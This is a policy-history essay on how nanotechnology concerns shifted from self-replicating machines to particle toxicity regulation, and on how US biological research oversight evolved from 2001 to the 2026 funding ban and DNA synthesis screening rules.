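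The chapter found few historical precedents for successfully resisting such changes. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in the early nineteenth century, only moved the business elsewhere. In 1830, rioters under the name of "Captain Swing" destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in southern England and, by the chapter's account, kept the old methods of harvesting for more than a generation. The chapter doubted that anyone could repeat this in a world with so much trade and travel. It attributed the Luddites' violence to a sudden change that hit many people in one area and left them with no safety net. This implies that slower change and better support for the unemployed would help, but the chapter made no specific proposal for either.

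CRN went a little further in the interview *Revolution in a Box*, where it defined responsible development to include preventing monopoly, sharing the benefits widely and averting "severe economic disruption". The restricted nanofactory could have served some of these aims, because the central library would have a record of what people made and could charge for it. But Phoenix and Treder designed the charges to pay design owners, and said further regulation would be needed to protect existing commercial and military institutions. They did not suggest using the money to support workers whose factories had closed.

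The economist Robin Hanson asked which features of the technology would cause which economic effects. His *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* starts with the mildest assumption and adds one more at each step.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Main economic effects |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | New products, such as smaller computers and medical implants |
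| General plants | Factories that make many kinds of goods replace most specialised ones | Faster product changes, production nearer to customers, workers with less specialised skills |
| Local production | Small general plants in or near homes do most manufacturing | Very little work left in making or transporting goods |
| Over-capacity | Local plants are so cheap that they usually stand idle | Design and marketing account for most of the cost, as with software |
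| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | A large and sudden advantage for whoever does it first |

Hanson considered the earlier scenarios more likely and the later ones more important if they happened. In the third, a company that owned the technical standard for home factories could dominate the economy, much as Microsoft and Intel dominated personal computing. Sellers might also stop charging for each item, and a customer could instead spend most of their income on one "lifestyle package" of designs for clothes, furniture, food and cars, paying separately for materials and energy. In the fifth scenario, the size of the advantage would depend on how expensive production had been just before. How suddenly it came would depend on how long a copy took to make, how far the leader was ahead of its rivals, and whether designs that used the cheaper production were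 ready.

Only the last scenario involves self-reproduction. In the third, most jobs in manufacturing and transport could disappear even though the plants cannot copy themselves and pose no risk of gray goo. The Foresight rule against autonomous replicators would not apply to such plants, and CRN's central controller would approve them. Economic disruption therefore needed its own tools, but Hanson proposed none in his short, preliminary analysis.

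## Nanotechnology rules, 2003–2020: from self-replicating machines to particle safety

Less than two months after the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology called for a global administration, the United States chose a research programme instead. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which President Bush signed on 3 December 2003, authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. Less than 1 percent was for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the only one of the five whose main job is to regulate pollution and chemicals.

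By then, most people who worked in nanotechnology used the word for anything with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, such as the fine powders in sunscreen. Few of them were trying to build Drexler's molecular factories, which caused much of the public alarm.

### What Congress asked

Congress took the alarm seriously enough to order two studies from the National Research Council, the arm of the US National Academies that advises the government. One was to consider whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, and the Act listed six topics for it: self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and artificial intelligence. The first few were familiar from the Foresight Guidelines. Economic disruption was not on the list. The Act required an advisory panel to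 check that the programme dealt with "workforce concerns", but its main economic question was how to increase nanotechnology's effect on the economy.

The other study was to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to manufacture things. In self-assembly, molecules come together into a structure unaided, as water molecules do in an ice crystal, whereas Drexler's assemblers would put them in place. The bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2003 would have required a study of molecular manufacturing instead, and Drexler's supporters blamed a trade group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, for the change.

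### The feasibility dispute

The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules. He raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that an assembler would have to control all the atoms around the one it was moving, and the many arms this required would not fit because they would be made of atoms too. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that some atoms would bond to the arm and not come off.

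Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that an enzyme joins molecules without gripping every atom, and that an assembler would similarly hold a reactive molecule by one end and press it against the right spot. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published two days before Bush signed the Act, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, so machines that used them could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would use neither enzymes nor water, because positioning the molecules would be enough to steer the reaction. Smalley ended the exchange by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

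Smalley's first argument attacked a design Drexler had not proposed. But Smalley was right to ask for chemistry that had been shown to work, and Drexler had mostly calculations.

The National Research Council's review, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), went beyond the wording of the Act and considered Drexler's proposal. It found some evidence that tools can direct chemical reactions by positioning atoms and molecules. Researchers had used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out every step of a simple reaction, and in 2004 others had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. These experiments were slow and very difficult, but a factory would need high speed, very few errors and near-perfect energy efficiency.

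The committee thought simple self-assembly could not make very complex products, mainly because it has no way to correct errors. Each added part makes a perfect product less likely. If each part independently has a one in a million chance of going wrong, about 37 percent of products with a million parts would be perfect, compared with about 1 in 22,000 products with ten million parts. Living cells and factories sort and repair parts along the way, and a molecular factory would have to do the same.

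The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets. The comparison was not entirely dismissive, since rockets did reach orbit, though only 54 years later. The committee's conclusion was fair on the evidence, but it gave officials no reason to start planning.

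### The British report of 2004

In Britain, alarm about nanotechnology came from Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) and from 2003 newspaper headlines linking Prince Charles with "grey goo". That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. According to the campaign group Corporate Watch (2004), the science minister wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare nanotechnology safe.

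The inquiry soon moved away from replicators. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) describes a workshop where many participants thought self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible, while some experts wanted more study of carbon nanotubes and other particles. The final report, published in July 2004, discussed grey goo only in an appendix. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research*, the report said there was no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future and that regulators should focus on more pressing matters.

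Very small particles are a concern partly because chemical reactions happen at surfaces. For a solid sphere:

*surface area ÷ mass = 6 ÷ (density × diameter)*

Making particles a hundred times narrower therefore gives the same weight of material a hundred times the surface area. A tonne of titanium dioxide, a white pigment also used in sunscreen, has a surface area of about 0.7 square kilometres as spheres 2 micrometres across, and about 70 square kilometres as spheres 20 nanometres across. Small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot.

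Anthony Seaton, a physician in the working group, recalls in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) that the physicists dealt with grey goo "from first principles". The medical risks were harder to assess because little was known about how nanoparticles affect cells. The group reasoned by analogy, comparing nanotubes with asbestos and rounder particles with air pollution. It recommended that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, that consumer products containing nanoparticles undergo a full safety assessment, and that manufacturers list the particles as ingredients. It also wanted a ban on using free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until more was known. By 2009, people were releasing them at 45 sites around the world to clean soil or water.

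The Royal Society describes nanoparticles as "one small area of nanotechnologies" on the page introducing its 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, but nanoparticles became the main subject of regulation.

### The American review and who gained

The other half of the American review, the National Research Council's *Responsible Development of Nanotechnology* (2006), shows how far attention had moved. Congress had asked about self-replicating machines, encryption and defences, but the chapter's main text mentions none of them. It discusses toxicology, workers' safety and chemical law. Ethical and social questions "were not a central issue" for the committee.

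Concern about engineered particles was justified. Studies of incidental fine particles, such as soot, outnumbered studies of engineered ones by about 100 to 1, and their results did not apply to engineered particles. When two teams put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats in 2004, the effects differed from those of carbon black. The committee asked for more safety research, which was to receive 3.7 percent of the federal nanotechnology budget in 2006.

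The replicator framing had brought attention to the Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and had given opponents of the whole field a frightening image. The particle framing helped many more people. Companies and chemists could separate their products from doomsday stories, toxicologists could apply for grants, and regulators could use laws and tests they already had. Seaton thought the British report had helped avoid a fight like the one over genetically modified crops. Some critics of industry gained too. The ETC Group had demanded a moratorium, but its *UK Report* (2004) counted "more hits than misses" in the British report, and British trade unions used the findings to press for limits on workers' exposure.

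This does not prove that anyone adopted the particle framing for advantage. Products with nanoparticles were on sale and assemblers did not exist, so an official with no stake might well have made the same choice. The change of wording in the 2003 Act looks like a clearer case of influence, since one chamber had passed a rival draft. But the change made little difference, because the committee answered the omitted question anyway.

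### A trial of stewardship

In January 2008 the EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which asked companies to volunteer information about the nanomaterials they made, imported or used. In 2005 an advisory committee had suggested criteria for judging such a scheme, including the participation rate and the amount and quality of the information. The agency contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the results.

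| Level | What participants offered | Taking part after six months | Taking part by 8 December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Information they already had | 16 companies and associations | 29 companies and associations |
| In-Depth | New tests, planned with the EPA | 1 company | 4 companies |

The 29 basic participants reported 123 materials, and seven more had promised to report. The participants were fairly open about uses and handling, but very few sent studies of how toxic a material was or what happened to it in the environment. All four in-depth volunteers worked with carbon nanotubes or other carbon particles.

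The EPA compared the submissions with two public databases to see what was missing. It identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Participants had reported 28 of them, but only 15 as commercial products and the other 13 for research. Coverage is lower when each material is counted separately, because one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) put it at less than 10 percent of more than 1,000 materials.

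The EPA concluded that the programme "can be considered successful" but that many of the gaps it had hoped to fill remained, and said it was considering using its compulsory powers. Through the programme, the agency learned which materials were on the market, at little cost to companies, but it failed to find out whether those materials were safe.

The law firm Hunton & Williams (2008) had pointed out that taking part might draw attention to a company's failures to comply with existing law. A company that volunteered bad news would also have been worse off than a competitor that kept quiet. A similar British scheme drew only about a dozen submissions in two years.

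### Compulsory rules

In January 2017, the EPA issued a compulsory reporting rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Companies had until August 2018 to report nanoscale materials they had made or processed in the previous three years, including the amounts, uses, workers' exposure and any health data they held. They must normally report a new material 135 days before production. The rule exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million and some substances, such as zinc oxide. Because it does not require testing, it can improve the agency's knowledge of the market but cannot fill the gap in toxicology.

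France had shown earlier how much difference mandatory reporting makes. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year there has had to declare it, and the national register received more than 3,000 declarations in its first year. That figure is not directly comparable with the EPA's, because several companies in a supply chain may declare the same material.

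The European Union adopted its cosmetics regulation in 2009 and applied it from July 2013. Manufacturers must put the word "nano" in brackets after the names of nanoscale ingredients on the label. They must also notify the European Commission about most of these ingredients six months before sale, and the Commission can ask its scientific advisers for an opinion. Colourants, preservatives and sunscreen filters need approval. These rules are close to what the British report had recommended in 2004. In 2024 the EU used these powers to ban several nanoscale ingredients, including gold, platinum and copper. In the United States, the food and drug statute prevented effective oversight of cosmetics and dietary supplements, two uses with high human exposure, according to Resources, a magazine from the think tank Resources for the Future.

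The EU's general chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. It requires companies to register any substance they make or import at a tonne or more a year, and to show how people can use it safely. At first it did not say how to treat a nanoscale form of a familiar chemical. Since January 2020, companies have had to describe each nanoscale form, or each group of similar ones, and assess its safety. The registration threshold is still based on weight, which suits bulk chemicals better than materials whose effects may depend on their surface area.

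### Passive and active nanostructures

One attempt to keep the wider risks in view came from the International Risk Governance Council, a foundation in Geneva. Mihail Roco, a leading figure in the American nanotechnology programme, and the German sociologist Ortwin Renn led the work. Roco and Renn, in *Nanotechnology Risk Governance*, divide the technology into four generations, with the dates when they expected products to begin appearing:

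- passive nanostructures, such as coatings and particles that keep stable properties in use (2000);
- active nanostructures, such as targeted drugs, which change as they work (2005);
- systems of many nanostructures, such as artificial organs (2010);
- molecular nanosystems, built from individually designed molecules (2015–2020).

The passive generation formed "Frame 1". Its main problem was a lack of data on toxicity and exposure, so Roco and Renn recommended testing, along with voluntary codes until formal rules were ready. The other three generations formed "Frame 2", where people might disagree about whether they wanted the products at all. For these products, the framework called for scenario exercises and public debate before companies settled their designs.

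The framework listed social risks in both frames. Even for passive materials, these included criminal or terrorist use, an arms race and an uneven division of benefits between countries. Frame 2 added the economic effects of mass use and the spread of military devices, such as tiny airborne cameras, to the public. The framework thus covered accidents, economic disruption and abuse, but its proposals for the last two were much vaguer than those for toxicity.

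At a conference in July 2006, most participants liked the two frames. NGO representatives thought the framework gave too little weight to military uses, surveillance and the interests of poor countries, and suggested working towards treaties. Others said Frame 2 was so general that it could apply to any technology.

The Council had no power to make rules, and agencies mainly adopted the part of its framework that matched their existing duties. In *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development* (2010), Roco, Harthorn and colleagues reported that governance had concentrated on passive nanostructures and that voluntary reporting had had "limited impact". The admission is more credible because Roco had promoted both the technology and the framework.

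### "Magic Nano"

The framework had also warned that one serious incident could discredit everything called nanotechnology. In Germany in the spring of 2006, dozens of people had already complained of breathing problems within days of the launch of a bathroom cleaner called "Magic Nano", and several went to hospital. Some activist groups called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology, and newspapers in several countries ran the story on their front pages. The German government then announced that the product contained no nanotechnology. Marchant and colleagues note that interest in the victims faded quickly, although their injuries were no less serious.

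They see this as evidence of a double standard, and their argument is persuasive about the press. But the name could do such damage partly because the public had no reliable way to check what was in the product. The same was true of harmless goods. When the EPA examined an inventory of 606 consumer products advertised as using nanotechnology, it could not identify any nanoscale material in 66 of them. A compulsory register would have helped to establish sooner what the German product contained.

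### Five lessons

Marchant and colleagues published their advice on nanotechnology in 2009, drawing on earlier disputes over nuclear power, modified crops and other technologies:

1. Keep public trust, because one accident or false assurance can undo years of work. Surveys suggested that the public wanted government to take an active part.
2. Do not regulate a product more strictly just because of the technology behind it.
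3. Make rules that can adapt, for example by giving them an expiry date or requiring regular reviews.
4. Address social and moral concerns as well as safety.
5. Start coordinating internationally before national rules harden, perhaps with a loose framework agreement.

They admit that the first two may conflict, since the public may trust only rules that single out the technology. The second is also weaker for nanoparticles than for modified crops, because reducing a particle's size can itself change its toxicity.

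The fourth lesson concerns what regulators may legally consider. When the FDA was deciding whether to allow milk and meat from cloned animals, thousands of people objected on social and ethical grounds. The agency replied that Congress had not made it responsible for such questions. Marchant and colleagues think this was legally correct but short-sighted. In a 2005 poll, 63 percent of respondents wanted regulators to consider ethics in decisions about cloned and genetically modified animals. Under federal rules, boards that review experiments on people are likewise instructed not to consider the long-range effects of applying the results.

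Several of the "social and moral" concerns that Marchant and colleagues describe are economic: the power of companies to reshape society, the fair distribution of benefits, and the replacement of small farms by large ones. The Toxic Substances Control Act let the EPA consider what a rule would cost industry, but gave it no authority to restrict a safe material because it would put other people out of work.

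Widening the agencies' powers would cause other problems. People agree that tumours are bad but disagree about whether having fewer, larger farms is bad, and a regulator's moral judgements might change with each election. Marchant and colleagues therefore suggest, as a first step, giving each agency an ethical and social advisory committee. Such a committee could record a concern about jobs, but the agency could act on it only if it had the legal power to do so.

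### What the particle framing missed

Later evidence supported the concern about particles. In July 2009 the Responsible Nano Forum's contributors knew of nobody harmed by engineered nanomaterials. A few weeks later, Chinese doctors reported that seven women had developed serious lung disease after working with a nanoparticle coating in a badly ventilated room, and that two had died. Other scientists doubted that the particles were to blame. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, which supports part of the asbestos analogy. Rules about self-replicating machines would not have protected workers handling these materials.

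The loss of interest in replicators has done no visible harm, because nobody has built one. Drexler himself came to regard the subject as a distraction, complaining in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that it had "diverted attention from serious issues", including strategic competition between countries. But officials who dropped grey goo mostly dropped those issues too, though some of the issues did not depend on assemblers. For example, tiny surveillance devices do not need to self-replicate, and a nontoxic new material can still ruin the producers of an old one. The rules of 2009 to 2020 cover a particle's effects on the body and the environment, and leave surveillance and economic disruption to other laws, if any apply.

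## Biological research, 2001–2026: adding misuse to safety rules

For 25 years, American rules on biological research dealt mainly with accidents. The NIH wrote its 1976 guidelines on the assumption that nobody in a laboratory would release organisms deliberately, and the organisers of the Asilomar conference had kept weapons off the agenda. In September and October 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress and the country's scientific bodies then extended the rules to cover deliberate abuse, largely by giving more work to the agencies and committees that already oversaw laboratory safety.

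International inspection was not an option, because in July 2001 the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspectors would miss hidden work and expose commercial and defence secrets. Counting material, as the IAEA does with plutonium, would also be of little use for microbes, because a small sample can grow into a large one.

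### Licensing people and laboratories

The American licensing scheme grew out of an earlier scare. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to a white supremacist group, bought plague bacteria by mail order. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could convict him only of fraud. In 1996 Congress told the government to list dangerous microbes and toxins, now called select agents, and to register laboratories that sent or received them. Laboratories that only kept existing stocks did not have to register, so in October 2001 the FBI had no complete list of the places that held anthrax.

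The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime to hold a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify, a test much like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also barred some groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, from handling select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required every laboratory with a listed agent to register, even if it never shipped one.

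A laboratory that wants to work with one of the roughly sixty agents on the list applies to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, depending on whether the agent threatens people or farming. It must explain how it will keep the agent contained and secure. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Inspectors then visit, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release.

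The programme has uncovered far more accidents than crimes. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported hundreds of possible releases and 11 infections among their staff, but the CDC confirmed no thefts. The checks may have deterred thieves, or few people may have intended to steal. An inventory is also a poor way to detect the theft of a pathogen, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more.

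Licensing had costs. A team at Carnegie Mellon University calculated in 2010 that published papers on anthrax and Ebola, two of the listed agents, cost two to five times as much to produce as they had before the new laws. Some of that increase probably came from the growth in biodefence funding after 2001, much of which went to new buildings and researchers new to the field.

The threat of prosecution can also discourage the reporting that accident prevention depends on. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived, and Butler soon signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later withdrew it. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him of sending plague samples to Tanzania without the right permit and of financial offences that the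 investigation had uncovered. He went to prison for two years. Other scientists could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to report a missing vial.

### The authorised researcher

The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax mailer was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades and had helped investigators analyse the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, saying he had acted alone.

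In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory evidence. The FBI had matched mutations in the mailed spores to a flask in Ivins's care. The committee found the match consistent with the FBI's account but said that other explanations were possible and the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. The Justice Department replied that its case also rested on other evidence, such as the nights he had spent alone in the laboratory.

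If the FBI was right about Ivins, the licensing system of 2002 would not have stopped the attack. He had no criminal record and had good professional reasons to handle anthrax, and he kept his access for several years after the new law took effect. If the FBI was wrong, the attacker may still have been an insider, since only about twenty laboratories are known to have held the strain in the letters. Licensing keeps out strangers and people with bad records but does little to stop a trusted employee, and the biodefence programmes that followed the attack increased the number of trusted employees to more than 10,000.

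In 2012 the government added a stricter tier for the most dangerous agents. Laboratories must now assess whether a person is suitable before granting access, and colleagues must report worrying behaviour. Such reporting is the kind of mutual observation Reynolds hoped for from a profession with good norms. Identifying attackers accurately is hard when they are so rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is dangerous, and an assessment catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about a hundred harmless people for every dangerous one, and employers who learn this will be tempted to ignore the warnings.

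### The Fink report

Licences control samples, but published research can also help an attacker. In 2001 Australian scientists working on pest control reported that they had unexpectedly made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The following year an American team built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. The National Research Council asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, how to reduce such risks without crippling biology. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), named seven kinds of experiment that should have a review before they begin. These were experiments that would:

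- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more harmful, or a harmless one dangerous;
- help it spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn it into a weapon.

The committee wanted to screen for misuse through the system already used to prevent accidents. Under the NIH guidelines, universities already had biosafety committees that reviewed proposals for recombinant DNA work, and the Fink report recommended that they also screen for the seven categories. Hard cases would go to NIH's advisory committee. Scientists and journals would decide for themselves what to publish, with help from a new national board.

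Having biosafety committees review research for misuse made practical sense because the committees already existed and researchers were used to them. But their expertise was in airflow, protective clothing and waste. To judge misuse, they would have to guess what an unknown reader in another country might do with a result, and they had no special knowledge of that.

The government adopted only part of the plan. In 2004 it created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members came mostly from universities and could only give advice. The board proposed a review system in 2007, but federal policy did not require one until 2012, after a dispute over bird flu research.

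### The bird-flu papers

The H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The teams had produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

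That December the NSABB unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Its test was whether the harm from misuse would outweigh the benefit to public health. The board had no power over the journals, but both journals were willing to cooperate if the government could get the missing details to researchers who needed them. Officials found no workable way to do this. Under a presidential directive of 1985, federally funded basic research was to be either classified or unrestricted.

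A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication. The board looked at revised papers in March, along with new data suggesting that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within three months.

The Dutch government made the only binding decision in the affair when it insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April.

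The case gives some support to the idea that how a risk is framed determines which tools are used against it. The government had set up the NSABB to consider misuse, so the argument centred on publication, although keeping a paper secret does not stop a virus escaping from the laboratory. But publication was also the only decision left, because the experiments were finished. NIH had paid for them without reviewing the security risks. Flu researchers did respond to safety concerns by voluntarily pausing the research for a year from January 2012.

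The White House issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" in March 2012, the day before the board's second vote. It covered 15 agents and seven kinds of effect, most adapted from the Fink report. Agencies had to identify research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm, and reduce that risk. From 2015, universities had to do the same.

### The pause of 2014

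Three accidents in the summer of 2014 turned attention back to safety. The CDC found that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. It also admitted sending out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The two CDC laboratories had licences under the select agent rules.

In October the White House paused new funding for "gain-of-function" studies, a loose term for research that gives an organism new abilities. The pause covered projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The White House also asked privately funded researchers to stop such work voluntarily. NIH halted about twenty projects and later exempted roughly half of them.

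The pause was meant to allow time for weighing risks against benefits, and the published estimates of the risk could hardly have been further apart. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby started from the select agent records, which showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work, or about 0.2 percent a year. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5 and 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives:

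*0.2% × 5% to 60% = about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year*

A single laboratory would therefore start a pandemic about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. Because a flu pandemic could kill many millions of people, even the lower risk implies an average of about 2,000 deaths per year of work. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had vaccinated staff and far better safeguards than average, and calculated that it would start a pandemic once in 33 billion years. He was right that an average may not describe the best laboratories, but he assumed that several safeguards would fail independently, the same weak assumption that nanotechnology's advocates made. Rules that require benefits to exceed risks are hard to apply when experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of millions.

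### Reviews in 2017 and 2024

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a new review. A department committee would examine proposals likely to create or enhance a pathogen that was highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. To approve one, it had to find that the potential benefits justified the risks and that no equally effective, safer method existed. The committee worked in private. It saw only a handful of projects because the funding agency first had to decide that a project met the definition. NIH staff decided that the definition did not cover a bat coronavirus research grant, part of which went to a laboratory in Wuhan.

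The COVID-19 pandemic made that decision notorious. Nobody has established whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory, but the possibility of a laboratory accident was a strong reason for wider review. In May 2024 the White House combined the misuse and pandemic policies into one, which covered many more agents and required a second, higher-level review for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Institutions had a year to prepare.

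On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. He ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

### The funding ban of 2026

The White House approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 but leaves the select agent rules in place. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

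| Measure | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Funding agencies, later institutions too | Could somebody directly misapply the results? |
| 2014 pause | White House, with exemptions from NIH | Would the work make flu, SARS or MERS more harmful or transmissible? |
| 2017 review | HHS committee, on referral | Do the benefits of enhancing a likely pandemic pathogen justify the risks? |
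| 2024 policy | Institutions and agencies, with a higher review for pandemic pathogens | Misuse and pandemic risk, weighed against benefits |
| 2026 policy | Researchers and institutions first, then one federal review body | Could any of seven effects cause "significant negative societal consequences"? |

Agencies may not fund research that seeks any of the seven effects, or runs a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences could be that serious. The ban covers any harmful biological agent, not just those on a fixed list. If a project only might produce such an effect, a single review body must first confirm that it falls outside the ban. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals are affected, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

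The seven effects cover six of the seven categories in the Fink report, all except turning an agent into a weapon. They also include making a population more vulnerable and recreating an extinct pathogen, both of which officials had added in 2012. The wording is close to that of the 2012 policy, but the purpose has changed. In 2004 the categories identified experiments that committees should review more closely in case somebody misused the results. The 2026 policy uses them to define research the government will not fund, whether the danger is an attack or a leak. This is good evidence of path dependence, since a list drawn up because of terrorism is now part of a policy motivated more by fear of a laboratory accident.

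A list designed for choosing which experiments to review may work badly as a list of bans. Many ordinary experiments change how a microbe responds to drugs or which cells it infects, so the policy's reach depends almost entirely on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". The policy states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote tells reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy is meant to discourage all research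 on infectious disease.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that a ban will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. That would work well against accidents but do less to prevent misuse, since a well-run laboratory still publishes its results.

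The ban applies only to federal money. Institutions that take such money must also report privately funded work of this kind each year, but laboratories without federal grants need not. Research done entirely on computers remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor how biologists use AI. The policy mentions economic harm, such as lost trade in a farm product, only as a result of a biological disaster.

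Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Projects already suspended stay paused until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

NIH is rewriting the accident rules separately. In August it published a draft to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that descend from Asilomar. The new version would cover all biohazards, however scientists made them, and cut paperwork for low-risk work (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). If NIH adopts it, the United States will regulate the hazard instead of the technique, almost fifty years after the first guidelines.

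### Screening DNA orders

Few laboratories make long pieces of DNA themselves; they order them from specialist companies. These companies are an unusual choke point because they began screening orders before any government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private firms developed screening software after the poliovirus synthesis of 2002, and that some suppliers were using it voluntarily by the mid-2000s.

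To screen an order, a supplier uses software to compare it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If the software flags the order, staff ask what it is for and may refuse it or tell the authorities. Nearly all customers are legitimate, so a supplier pays for many checks that find nothing, and a competitor that skips them can charge less.

The federal government recommended screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids in 2010 and updated its advice in 2023. In April 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal research funding that grantees buy only from suppliers that screen, though suppliers could attest to their own screening. The executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace this framework within 90 days. Its replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026.

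Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening systems and test them. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, with a system that NIST has verified. They must also confirm the customer's identity, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. HHS will publish a list of suppliers that qualify (CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

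Under the new purchasing rules, people and institutions with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from listed suppliers starting 13 July 2027, and benchtop machines starting 11 October 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin on research rules. Until then the older requirements apply. An institution can lose its funding for up to five years over a breach, even if only one researcher was responsible.

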